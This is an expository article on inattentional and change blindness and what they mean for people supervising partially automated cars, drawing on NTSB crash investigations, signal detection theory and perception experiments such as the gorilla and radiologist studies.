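# Inattentional blindness, change blindness and human supervision of automated systems

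## What supervising an automated system asks of a person

A person who supervises an automated system watches a machine carry out a task and steps in when it fails. Pilots supervise autopilots this way, and a growing number of drivers supervise cars that steer themselves. Supervision relies on human attention, which has gaps that psychologists have studied since the 1950s, at first in listening and later in vision. People attending to one thing often fail to report something else that is plainly visible but unexpected (inattentional blindness). They also often fail to notice that a scene has changed, usually because an interruption hides the motion that the change would cause (change blindness). A machine that rarely fails makes both problems worse, because its supervisor has little to notice and a lot of time to attend to something else.

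### A stopped car in San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a man was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E from San Antonio to Houston with BlueCruise switched on. BlueCruise is Ford's hands-free system for motorways, which keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. The Ford hit a stationary Honda CR-V in the centre lane at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the man nor his car had braked or steered to avoid it. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the crash in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026).

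The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. At least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. A woman driving ahead of the Ford had changed lanes in time to avoid it. The Ford driver was following directions on his centre screen to a charging station. His car alerted him 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the impact, each time because he had looked away from the road for at least five seconds. In the last five seconds he glanced at the road three times, and the final glance lasted 0.2 seconds. (NTSB's description of the recorded data puts the three glances at 0.4 seconds in total at most, but one passage of its analysis gives about 1 second.) He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

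The car's systems did not make up for the driver's distraction. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph. The separate automatic emergency braking system never activated; it brakes only when the camera and radar together detect an obstacle with high confidence. The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's distraction and overreliance on the automation, and listed the car's failure to detect the Honda as a contributing factor. It could not establish why the Honda had stopped, although the Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the Texas standard for presuming impairment.

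The pattern extends beyond one manufacturer. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes a crash in Jiangxi Province in October 2025, when a Changan car under driver assistance hit a broken-down semi-trailer, killing a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and official investigators named over-reliance and distraction as the primary causes.

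### The supervision chain

To prevent a crash like these, the person in the driver's seat has to do five things:

1. Look towards the place where trouble may appear.
2. Notice the hazard.
3. Understand that the machine will not cope with it.
4. Decide what to do instead.
5. Act.

The supervisor fails if any step fails, so even small failure rates at each step can add up to a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver has a 95% chance of getting each of the five steps right, provided the earlier ones went right. The chance of getting all five right is then 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, so the driver would fail in nearly one emergency in four.

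The driver also has to complete all the steps within the same few seconds. The NTSB's report covers a second crash, in Philadelphia eight days later, in which another Mach-E in hands-free mode struck two stopped cars and killed two people. The driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. The sight line was at least 524 feet, which gave her about 5 seconds at her speed of 71 mph. At the posted limit of 45 mph, she would have had 7.9 seconds for the same five steps.

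A delay in the first step can also slow the later ones. The NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared only after drivers had looked back at the road, leaving them about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. After glances inside the car shorter than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed. After glances longer than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds on average and crashed more often. The drivers were steering manually, so these figures are only a rough guide to how people respond when supervising an automated car.

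Noticing a stationary car is harder than the long sight line in San Antonio suggests. In sparse traffic at night, the main cue that a car ahead is stationary is looming, the growth of its image on the retina. If the Honda was about 1.75 metres wide, it spanned roughly a quarter of a degree of the driver's view twelve seconds before impact, half a degree at six seconds, one degree at three seconds and three degrees at one second. The image grows slowly until there is hardly any time left to respond. A driver who looks at the road only in brief glances has little chance of seeing this growth.

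The third step is easy to overlook because it does not exist in ordinary driving. A supervisor can see the hazard and still wait for the machine to deal with it, an error known as expectation mismatch. NTSB judged that the San Antonio driver understood his system. He had bought the car new, driven it nearly 12,000 miles, and spoken knowledgeably about it to Ford's staff. But he could not have learned from the owner's manual that the cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. If he had spotted the Honda early, he might reasonably have expected the car to slow down, but nobody can know whether he would have.

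Drivers do not work through these steps in order. They look again after noticing something, and sometimes they brake before they have decided anything. Separating the steps is still useful because they fail for different reasons. A camera that watches the driver's eyes may help with looking, but it does not help a driver who misjudges what the car can do.

### Attention and gaze

The first two steps depend on the difference between where a person looks and what they attend to. Attention is the mind's set of mechanisms for selecting some features, objects or places to process and suppressing others. Gaze is the direction of the eyes.

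Gaze and attention usually move together because people see fine detail only at the centre of their vision. Vision is sharpest in the fovea, which covers about 2° of the visual field, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. The fovea and a surrounding zone up to 5° across make up central vision. Peripheral vision is the rest, more than 95% of a field that spans over 200° from side to side. People therefore move their eyes to whatever they want to examine, which Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021) call overt attention in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, a review of more than 175 behavioural studies. People can also use covert attention, shifting their attention without moving their eyes, for example to plan the next eye movement.

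Where a driver looks is therefore an unreliable guide to what they have noticed. They may miss something in direct view or notice something without looking straight at it. Experienced drivers can hold a lane using peripheral vision alone, but they then respond slowly when a car ahead brakes suddenly. Peripheral vision also suffers from crowding, the difficulty of telling objects apart when they are close together, so a driver may detect a group of pedestrians at the kerb without being able to pick out any one of them.

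The opposite error, in which a person can look directly at an object without becoming aware of it, matters more for supervision. Accident researchers call this "looked but failed to see", and Kotseruba and Tsotsos connect it with crashes at T-junctions, where drivers pull out in front of an approaching motorcycle or car. The limits of peripheral vision probably contribute to some of these crashes too, since a motorcycle makes a small image that blends into the clutter around it. Eye-tracking evidence that a driver faced the hazard therefore does not establish that the driver noticed it.

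### Four ways to miss something

"The driver didn't see it" can describe several different failures, and writers do not always distinguish them. Hannon's *A Literature Review of Inattentional and Change Blindness in Transportation* (2009) applies both "inattentional blindness" and "change blindness" to people who are unaware of a change, and separates the two by cause. In inattentional blindness the person's attention is elsewhere, while in change blindness something such as a blink masks the change, or the change is very slow. Noba's textbook chapter *Failures of Awareness* defines inattentional blindness more narrowly, as missing an unexpected object or event, which need not involve a change to something already in view. The chapter is by one of the psychologists behind the experiment in which half the viewers of a ball game missed a person in a gorilla suit. The table uses the narrower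 definition because it keeps the two phenomena distinct.

| Failure | What the person misses | Why | Was the person looking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentional blindness | A visible, unexpected thing | Attention is on something else | Often yes, sometimes straight at it |
| Change blindness | A difference between the scene now and a moment ago | An eye movement, blink or obstruction hides the motion, or the change is very gradual | Often yes, before and after the change |
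| Ordinary distraction | Anything on the road in the meantime, expected or not | Another task takes the eyes, hands or thoughts | Often no, though a purely mental task leaves the eyes on the road |
| Vigilance decrement | Rare events that the person is watching for | Detection falls as time on watch grows | Usually yes |

Distraction is one cause of inattentional blindness, as when a driver deep in conversation fails to see a hazard in front of the car. The San Antonio crash was mostly ordinary distraction, because the driver was looking at a screen. But he looked up three times in the last five seconds, and the recordings do not show whether those glances were too short for him to see the Honda or whether he was still thinking about the map.

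Most people overestimate how much they notice, which makes supervision harder. Noba reports a national survey in which 78% agreed that people generally notice when something unexpected enters their field of view, even while attending to something else. People rarely find out what they have missed, so their experience seems to confirm this belief. The Ford driver told the company's staff that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

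### Sensitivity and criterion

A supervisor who misses a hazard may have failed to tell it from the background, or may have suspected it and waited for more evidence. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s for problems such as reading radar screens, separates the two. It sorts judgements into four outcomes. If a signal is present, the observer either reports it (a hit) or does not (a miss). If there is only noise, the observer either reports a signal (a false alarm) or correctly reports nothing.

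The standard model assumes that each occasion produces some amount of internal evidence. On noise occasions the evidence follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A signal shifts the distribution upwards by a distance d′ without altering its spread. The observer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds some threshold k. Write H for the hit rate, FA for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that turns a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 0.99. Then z(FA) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k, and subtracting one from the other gives the sensitivity:

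d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

The criterion c is the threshold measured from the midpoint between the two distributions, k − d′/2, which works out as:

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

A higher d′ means the observer is better at telling signal from noise. A positive c means the observer wants a lot of evidence before saying yes, and a negative c means a little is enough.

Here is an invented example. Three people each watch 100 road clips that contain a stopped car and 100 that do not.

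| Observer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 84 | 16 | 1.99 | 0 |
| Ben | 50 | 2 | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| Carla | 50 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Ben and Carla both miss half of the stopped cars. Ben tells the clips apart as well as Anna does but is reluctant to report a stopped car, so changing his instructions or the consequences he faces for a false alarm might be enough to make him miss fewer. Carla's sensitivity is half of Anna's. She needs a clearer picture or perhaps a rest, and urging her to report more readily would mostly add false alarms.

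Ford made the same trade-off with its cruise control. The NTSB reports that Ford disabled the system's response to stationary vehicles when the car is travelling at high speed, because the sensors may mistake signs, overpasses or bridge abutments for stopped cars, and braking unnecessarily endangers the traffic behind. In the theory's terms, Ford chose a very strict criterion, which reduced false alarms but made it certain that the system would miss stationary vehicles at those speeds. The driver had to notice them instead. Unfortunately, the conditions in which the sensors fail are also hard for people: high speed, darkness, and a stationary vehicle where nobody expects one.

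The formulas work better in the laboratory than on the road. They require a count of the occasions when nothing was wrong, but a continuous drive does not divide into separate occasions. They also require enough signals to estimate a hit rate, and a driver may go years without meeting a stopped car that the automation ignores.

### Who must watch and who must act

What a driver must do, legally and practically, depends on the car's level of automation. The usual scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). It comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. Two of the levels matter most for human supervision.

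At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver must watch the road continuously. According to a summary chart by SAE International (2021), the driver must supervise constantly and steer, brake or accelerate as needed for safety. The driver must also be ready to take control "with or without warning", according to *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the US industry association. The human is responsible for all five steps of the chain. BlueCruise is a Level 2 system, whether or not the driver's hands are on the wheel.

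At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does all of the driving under set conditions, and the person need not watch but must resume control when the car issues a takeover request. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) notes that this handover is not immediate, so an inattentive driver has some time to get ready. If the person does not respond, the car may use a fallback strategy of its own. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) gives stopping in the lane as an example. To take over, the person has to notice the request and then, within seconds, look at the road and make sense of a situation they have not been following.

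The levels describe the role designers expect each party to play, which may differ from what each party does. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops monitoring the road while adaptive cruise control is running. That person still has the role of driver, even while neglecting it. The San Antonio driver likewise remained the supervisor of his car throughout.

Regulators are allowing Level 2 cars to do more. Vezess' *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes United Nations rules from January 2026 under which Level 2 systems may start changing lanes or overtaking without the driver's separate approval, and on motorways may do so while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The driver remains responsible if the manoeuvre causes a crash, and so has to watch for manoeuvres the car starts as well as for hazards on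 the road.

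## Inattentional blindness, or missing the unexpected

Noticing the hazard is the second step in the supervision chain. This is hard to study when the hazard is unexpected, because people who know a test is coming start to look for it. Psychologists therefore give people an absorbing task, let something unexpected appear in plain view while they work, and ask afterwards whether they noticed it. The method works only once per person, because anyone who has heard the question will watch for something unexpected the next time.

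### The main experiments

Neisser and Becklen published one of the earliest of these studies in 1975. They superimposed two films, and viewers had to follow one and ignore the other. Noba describes another of Neisser's films, in which teams in white and black shirts each passed a ball around. Neisser filmed the teams separately and superimposed the footage, which made the players partly transparent. Viewers pressed a key for every pass by the white team. Partway through, a woman in a raincoat strolled across the scene carrying an umbrella, and viewers often missed her. The films looked ghostly, and for decades other researchers paid little attention to the results.

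Mack and Rock, who coined the term "inattentional blindness", simplified the method to a few lines on a screen. In their 1998 experiments, a person judges which arm of a briefly flashed cross is longer. After several rounds, another shape appears with the cross, and the experimenter asks whether the person saw anything else. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review by Hults, Ding and colleagues, reports that 25% to 75% of people typically miss the shape. Some experimenters then add two control rounds. In the divided-attention round, people still judge the cross but know that something else may appear. In the full-attention round, they ignore the cross and only look for the extra shape. If they easily see the shape in this round, poor visibility cannot explain why they missed it earlier.

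Simons and Chabris (1999) used the ball game again in *Gorillas in our midst*. Viewers counted the white team's passes while a woman in a gorilla suit walked into the middle of the game, thumped her chest and left. She was in view for about five seconds. Roughly half of the viewers failed to report her, even when the experimenters asked in several ways.

Most and colleagues (2001) replaced the film with black and white shapes moving around a computer screen, which made the display much easier to control. People counted how often the shapes of one colour bounced off the edges, and in a later round an extra object crossed the screen. About 30% missed a bright red cross, although nothing else on the screen looked like it.

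### What changes the odds of noticing

People notice an unexpected object more often when it resembles what they are looking for. In a study by Most and colleagues, participants who tracked black objects and ignored white ones noticed a dark grey object more often than a light grey one. The pattern reversed when participants tracked white objects. The objects were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the attentional set, the features a person is looking for.

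People can be much more likely to miss an unexpected object when it has the colour they are ignoring. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the bouncing task online with about 1,300 people, most of whom saw an extra black or white shape cross the display for five seconds. The shape was missed by 29% of people when it had the colour they were tracking and by 87% when it had the colour they were ignoring. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) point out in *Normal blindness* that viewers who counted the black team's passes were less likely to miss the gorilla, which was also black.

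An attentional set can also come from past surprises. In 2010 Simons made a sequel to the gorilla film for viewers who expected a gorilla. They watched for it and missed other unexpected events in the film, as he recounts in Smithsonian Magazine's *But Did You See the Gorilla*. A supervisor who has learned to watch for one kind of failure may likewise become worse at spotting a different one.

A harder task leaves less attention for anything else. Hults and colleagues describe an experiment by Hughes-Hallett and colleagues in which 73 surgeons and surgical residents watched a video of an operation. Some had to count the movements of two instruments, and the others just watched. Three of the 39 who counted noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 16 of the 34 who just watched. About nine in ten people in each group noticed a suture in the centre.

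The evidence is mixed on whether a central position makes an unexpected object easier to notice. The surgical study doesn't isolate the effect of position, because the swab and the suture differed in other ways too. Anyone who spotted one of them also had a reason to look for more. In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris found that how close an unexpected object was to where people were attending did not appear to affect whether they noticed it. They took this as a sign that people attend to objects and events rather than to regions of space.

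Displays that help people with their main task can, like a harder task, make them more likely to miss something unexpected. In a study by Dixon and colleagues, 32 surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model cadaver, and 15 of them saw outlines of important structures, such as the carotid arteries, drawn over the picture. These 15 steered more accurately than the 17 who saw the ordinary picture, but only 1 of them noticed either a loose screw or an optic nerve that was out of place, compared with 12 of the 17. The samples are small, but the difference is large, and similar studies with pilots suggest the same effect.

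Hults and colleagues count a miss as inattentional blindness only if the object was entirely unexpected, because people who expect something will set aside some attention for it. That rule sensibly keeps expectation from confounding experiments, but it does not mean that surprise causes the blindness. *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, a conference abstract (Rensink, 2025), describes a test of whether it does. Observers tracked moving items while another item briefly appeared among them on half of 300 trials, so they had good reason to expect it. If lack of expectation caused the blindness, they should have seen the extra item nearly every time. Rensink concluded that the cause was instead lack of attention, though the abstract gives no noticing rates.

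People can miss even what they are searching for. *A salient, expected target in an unexpected setting can produce inattentional blindness* (Ernst, Horstmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 25 people looked for a circle among rings that each had a tiny gap. The search was hard, and they missed 37% of the circles over 32 trials. On the next trial the gaps were five times larger, which should have made the circle easy to find, yet 36% of the people still missed it. On later trials with the same large gaps, they missed only 5% of the circles. On the first trial with large gaps, they had apparently kept searching in the way that suited the harder task. Hults and colleagues' definition would exclude this case, but overlooking a hazard this way is just as dangerous.

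### Large objects, direct gaze and expert eyes

Making an object bigger does not guarantee that people will see it. Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Each scan contained about ten nodules on average, according to Brigham and Women's Hospital. The last scan was a stack of 239 images, and the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into five consecutive ones. According to National Geographic, the gorilla faded in from half transparent to fully visible and then faded out. It was 48 times the size of an average nodule.

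Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report the gorilla, even when the researchers finally asked whether they had seen one. They had scrolled past it more than four times on average, and all of them saw it when the researchers showed them the image again, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla*. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those who missed it had looked directly at it.

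Missing a gorilla in a lung scan does no harm, but experts can also miss things that matter to their work. Simons and Schlosser (2017), in *Inattentional blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop*, cite an early case from aviation. Four airline pilots flew simulated landings with a head-up display, which projects flight information onto the view ahead. On one landing, they came out of low cloud with another jet on the runway ahead, filling much of the cockpit window. Two never saw it and landed. The other two tried to abort the landing, but too late. Four pilots are too few to estimate how often this happens.

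Simons and Schlosser tested many more people, 100 trainees and 75 experienced officers at a police academy in Illinois. Each carried out a mock traffic stop and had to decide whether to give the driver, an actor in a parked car, a ticket or a warning for running a stop sign. A realistic pistol lay on the dashboard in front of the passenger seat, in full view through the driver's window. Police officers must react to a visible gun, and everyone who noticed it either discussed it with the driver or drew their own weapon. The researchers could therefore score what people did as well as what they said.

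Among the trainees, 58% missed the gun, compared with 33% of the officers. The actor was polite in about half of the stops and hostile in the rest. Both groups noticed the gun slightly less often when he was hostile, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Experience seems to have helped the officers, but it is less clear why. Among officers, years on patrol had almost no correlation with noticing (0.08). Simons and Schlosser suggest that officers may inspect a car more efficiently at the start of a stop. Alternatively, they may no longer need to think about where to stand and what to say, which leaves them with spare attention. If so, experience helps by making the task easier rather than by improving perception, and the benefit could disappear in a novel or difficult situation.

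Other comparisons of experts and novices are less encouraging. The table compares the traffic stop study with the radiologist study and two other medical studies from Hults and colleagues' review.

| Task | Unexpected object | More experienced people who missed it | Less experienced people who missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic stop | Gun on the dashboard | 25 of 75 officers (33%) | 58 of 100 trainees (58%) |
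| Searching chest scans for nodules | Gorilla | 20 of 24 radiologists (83%) | 25 of 25 people without medical training (100%) |
| Reading a series of X-rays | Gorilla, in its most visible version | 17 of 26 fourth-year chiropractic students (65%) | 24 of 25 second-year students (96%) |
| Assessing patients before surgery | Gorilla's head in a chest X-ray | 524 of 547 anaesthesiologists (96%) | 141 of 152 residents (93%) |

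The chiropractic students saw three versions of the gorilla, so some of them may have been looking out for it by the end. The largest medical sample, the anaesthesiologists and residents, shows no benefit from experience. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found that fingerprint analysts missed a large gorilla hidden in a print more often than novices did. Robson and Tangen think expertise probably caused this, because analysts have learned to filter out whatever does not help them match prints.

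Radiologists sometimes miss medically important findings, although the gun example gives some support to the idea that experts filter out only what is irrelevant. In a study by Williams and colleagues, 50 radiologists searched scans for lung nodules. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Two thirds of the radiologists did not report the mass, and 30% did not report the nodes. Years of experience did not predict who reported these findings.

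There is also no obvious way to recruit people who are immune. Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 38 articles that found little connection between noticing unexpected objects and standard measures of cognitive ability, including those that predict how well people divide their attention. They suggest having someone with different expectations or goals review the same material.

### How people look but fail to see

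Wolfe and colleagues argue that people sometimes miss objects they look straight at as a by-product of attention working normally, and they call this "normal blindness". They extend the accident researchers' phrase "looked but failed to see" to any failure to respond to something clearly visible. This includes missing a gorilla, reading past a typo while proofreading, and failing to find a letter T among Ls, which happens on 5–10% of trials even though the T stays on the screen until people answer.

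Wolfe and colleagues start with a limit on how fast people can identify objects. The eyes rest on one spot for about 200–250 milliseconds before moving on. The functional visual field is the area around that spot within which a person can identify a given kind of object. In one of their displays of Ts and Ls, this area contains about 17 letters. No one proposes that people can process more than about 40 or 50 such letters a second, which would allow 8–12 per glance. At a more plausible 20 a second, people would process only 4 or 5 per glance, leaving most of the letters in the area unidentified.

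People may also fail to recognise an object they attend to. Wolfe and colleagues model recognition as a build-up of evidence towards a threshold. Because a person can work on only a few objects at once, the model must also include a timer that drops an object if recognition takes too long. They support this with an experiment in which people searched photographs for three specific things, such as a particular shoe, and for members of three categories, such as any fruit. When the specific targets were much more common, people missed the category targets at seven times the rate of the specific ones. There is no reason to think they attended to the fruit less often. But deciding that something is a fruit takes longer than recognising a shoe they have already seen, so a timer set for quick decisions would often run out before they had decided.

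Attention also steers people away from things. The radiologists were looking for small, white, round objects, and the gorilla was large, dark and irregular. Even if a radiologist attended to it, a gorilla in a lung is so improbable that it would need a lot of evidence to reach the threshold, and the timer might end the process first. The high threshold is usually useful because it prevents people from seeing things that are not there.

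People do not notice these gaps because the visual system fills them in. It roughly summarizes the statistics of the whole scene, and people experience a best guess based on that summary. After looking at one spot for a quarter of a second, they tend to feel that they have seen whatever was there.

If this account is right, people supervising automation are especially likely to miss unexpected events. They are looking for something like "anything the machine will not handle", a very broad category whose members are rare and do not look alike. Recognition would be slow, the threshold high and the timer short. Telling supervisors to concentrate harder would not change this much.

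Wolfe and colleagues see some value in a second observer, because what any one person misses is partly due to chance. If two people each miss 30% of hazards independently, together they will miss only 9%. The gain would be smaller when the two share an attentional set, as two radiologists looking for nodules do.

Some psychologists think the account groups too many kinds of miss under one mechanism. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023), in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, distinguish six senses in which a person might fail to see something and discuss how experiments could tell them apart.

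### Do people who deny noticing see nothing?

Nearly all of these experiments depend on people's own reports. Nartker and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes people seem blinder than they are. "Did you notice anything unusual?" is a yes/no question, so the answer depends on a person's criterion for saying yes as well as on what they saw. Even if they glimpsed something, people may say no because they doubt that it counts as unusual, fear having to describe it, or worry that admitting to it will look like neglecting the task.

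The team made three main changes to the usual procedure. After the yes/no question, they asked a forced-choice question about the object, such as which side it had been on. In three of the five experiments, they also asked some people the same questions when no extra object had appeared, which gave them a false-alarm rate. Since each person can be surprised only once, they recruited thousands of people online and analysed the pooled answers as if they came from a single observer. The paper reports over 25,000 participants, but the analysed samples add up to about 19,000, so the larger figure apparently includes people whom the team excluded.

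The first experiment used Mack and Rock's cross, with a red line appearing on one side of the display for a fifth of a second. Of 374 people, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. When asked to guess which side the line had been on, 63.6% of those 107 chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected by chance. As a group, they therefore had some information about a line they had all denied noticing.

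The fifth experiment is the largest, with 10,830 people, and shows how the criterion comes in. People counted the bounces of white squares, and three quarters of them saw an orange or green shape cross the display for five seconds. Of those, 71% said that they had noticed something. So did 7.3% of the people who saw no extra shape (after a small statistical correction). The formulas for sensitivity and criterion then give:

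z(0.71) ≈ 0.553 and z(0.073) ≈ −1.454

d′ = 0.553 − (−1.454) ≈ 2.01

c = −½[0.553 + (−1.454)] ≈ 0.45

People therefore leaned towards saying no. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion (c = 0), the standard model predicts a hit rate of about 84% and a false-alarm rate of about 16%, almost the same as those of the invented observer Anna. Misses would fall from 29% to 16%, and false alarms would more than double. On this reading, nearly half of the measured blindness reflects how people answered the question.

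But the 2,339 people who denied noticing the shape knew little about it. Their sensitivity was 0.12 for its colour and 0.23 for its form, or roughly 52% and 55% correct, where guessing gives 50%. They did no better than chance at saying which side it had been on.

The journal, eLife, rated the evidence as convincing, but the two reviews it published with Nartker and colleagues' paper contain serious reservations. The first reviewer accepted the result but thought it modest. In the first experiment, 39 of the 107 non-noticers chose the wrong side. If guessers are right half the time, about 39 of the 68 correct answers were also guesses, and only about 29 people knew the answer. Counting those 29 as noticers lowers the rate of blindness from 28.6% to 20.9%. The table applies the reviewer's correction to all five experiments. Where people answered several questions about the object, the corrected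 rate depends on which answer one uses.

| Experiment | Unexpected object | People analysed | Said no although an object appeared | What these people could report above chance (d′) | Blindness after the reviewer's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red line, 0.2 seconds | 374 | 28.6% | Side (0.51) | 20.9% |
| 2 | Red or blue line, 0.2 seconds | 1,261 | 27.7% | Colour (0.38) | 23.0% |
| 3 | Red line, 0.2 seconds | 5,296 | 30.9% | Side | 27.3% |
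| 4 | Black or white shape, 5 seconds | 1,278 | 57.3% | Colour (0.82), form (0.21) | 39.7–55.1% |
| 5 | Orange or green shape, 5 seconds | 10,830 | 29.0% | Colour (0.12), form (0.23) | 26.4–28.7% |

(The colour result in the fourth experiment is probably too high. People seem to have guessed that they were more likely to have missed a shape in the colour they were ignoring, and answered accordingly.)

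Nartker and colleagues reject this arithmetic because it sorts people into those who saw and those who did not. They think perception comes in degrees, so researchers should measure how sensitive people were. This explains why the reviewer's correction for the fifth experiment is so much smaller than the one a neutral criterion implies. The reviewer counts people who could answer a follow-up question, while the signal detection model estimates how many more would have said yes if they had required less evidence, which would also have produced more false alarms.

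The reviewer also questioned a result from the third experiment, in which 204 non-noticers who said they were highly confident of having noticed nothing still located the line slightly better than chance. Eighteen of them then said they were highly confident about which side the line had been on, which suggests that they had misread the confidence scale. Fourteen of the 18 were right, and the reviewer expected the effect to vanish without those 14. Removing only people who answered correctly would be an unfair test, because it lowers the score whether or not the effect is real. Still, an effect that depends so heavily on a few odd responses is weak support for the claim that confident non-noticers see something. Non-noticers who were only moderately confident, a group three times as large, did not beat chance.

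A third complaint was that the experiments had no full-attention round. Without one, it is hard to know how many people would have missed the object even if they had been looking for it. Nartker and colleagues left the round out because researchers often use such rounds to exclude participants, which can distort the results. As the reviewer replied, researchers can run the round without excluding anybody.

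The second reviewer objected that the paper misdescribes earlier research, and listed 18 studies that had asked more than a single yes/no question. Nartker and colleagues replied that most of the follow-up questions in those studies were also yes/no questions and so had the same bias, and that people may be reluctant to take back a first answer. The reviewer also doubted that a correct guess shows awareness, because people can sometimes guess correctly about images they insist they never saw. Nartker and colleagues conceded that unconscious processing could explain their data, but thought some degree of conscious vision was more likely.

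Other evidence favours the traditional view. *Using virtual reality to induce multi-trial inattentional blindness* reports that 20 people repeatedly missed objects in a virtual environment. When they rated an object as unseen, they identified it correctly 23.4% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But 20 people could easily be too few to detect an effect as small as the one in Nartker and colleagues' fifth experiment.

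Several findings count against another possible explanation, that people see the object and forget it before anyone asks. If people were forgetting, awareness ratings in the virtual-reality experiment should have fallen as more time passed between the object's last appearance and the question, but they did not. Rensink tested the idea by using the briefly appearing items as cues. A cue that observers saw and then forgot should have affected them in the same way as one they reported seeing. Reported and unreported cues had different effects, and he concluded that the failure is mostly one of perception rather than memory. Nartker and colleagues also doubt that forgetting is the full explanation, because their non-noticers could still report some features afterwards.

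These results suggest that inattention usually weakens perception without eliminating it, and that simple yes/no questions overestimate inattentional blindness. They do not suggest that most people who deny seeing the gorilla saw it clearly.

### Acting without being asked

The traces of information that Nartker and colleagues found would be little help to a driver, who has to act without the prompt of a forced-choice question. In their fifth experiment, people who missed the moving shape had some information about its colour and form, but the researchers could detect none about which side it was on, and a driver needs to know that to steer away.

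The traffic stop is a better guide to supervision than a questionnaire because the participants had to act. An officer who suspected that there was a gun on the dashboard had good reason to look again and to speak up. A third of the officers still carried on with the stop. They would have been in the same danger whether they saw nothing or registered something too faint to act on.

People who notice an unexpected event do not always act on it. Simons and Schlosser describe an experiment in which people jogged behind a researcher and counted how often he touched his hat, while two men pretended to beat up a third beside the path. At night 65% of the joggers missed the fight, and in daylight 44% did. None of those who noticed it stopped to help.

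The dispute matters more for what people say after an accident. Someone who honestly says "I didn't see it" may have had a faint impression that they didn't count as seeing. The driver in San Antonio remembered "a black thing", which is consistent with partial awareness. Investigators should therefore be careful about treating such statements as a measurement of what a driver's eyes and brain took in.

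Whether any perception survives inattention also affects which remedies are worth trying. If none survives, the only remedy is to move the person's attention. If some weak evidence survives, it might also help to make people more willing to act on it, for instance by reducing the penalty for false alarms. Wolfe and colleagues list this as an open question. Asking more specific questions may help too. When Dixon and colleagues asked their 32 surgeons and trainees whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 4 said yes. When asked about the screw and the nerve by name, 13 said they had noticed at least one. Some of the 13 may have been agreeing with the question, and all answered after the task was over. A warning in a moving car would have to produce the same improvement within a few seconds, which none of these experiments tested.

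## Change blindness, or missing what has altered

Supervisors also have to notice changes in things they have already seen, such as a traffic light turning red or a symbol on a screen changing colour. People are usually good at this. But if something interrupts their view at the moment of the change, they can stare at the scene for many seconds without finding the difference, even when they know there is one.

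### How a change gets lost

A change normally produces a small burst of motion that quickly draws attention to where it happened. A blink, an eye movement or a blank screen alters the whole image at once, which hides the local motion. The viewer must then compare the scene with a memory of it, and that memory holds very little. In *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) cite earlier experiments in which people looked for changes in briefly flashed arrays of letters or figures. The participants did about as well as if they had been tracking four or five items picked at random.

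The limit matters most on crowded displays. Suppose an operator watches a screen with 40 symbols and is keeping four of them in mind. If one symbol changes during a blink, there is a 10% chance that it is one of those four. Operators do better than this when the symbols they keep in mind are the ones most likely to change, and worse when the change is somewhere they had no reason to watch.

Rensink and colleagues studied the effect with what is now called the flicker task. A photograph appeared for 240 milliseconds, followed by a grey blank for 80 milliseconds, and the pair then repeated. An altered version followed in the same way, so the two versions swapped every 640 milliseconds. This continued for up to a minute, until the viewer pressed a key and described the change. In each of the 48 photographs, an object vanished, moved or changed colour. Ten people took part in each experiment.

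Five other people had described the photographs beforehand. The researchers classed an object as being of central interest if at least three of them mentioned it, and of marginal interest if none did. Viewers took 4.7 seconds on average to find a central change and 10.9 seconds to find a marginal one, although the marginal changes were about a fifth larger in area. A few changes took some people 50 seconds. When the researchers removed the blanks, people found the changes in 0.9 seconds, and it no longer mattered whether the object was central or marginal.

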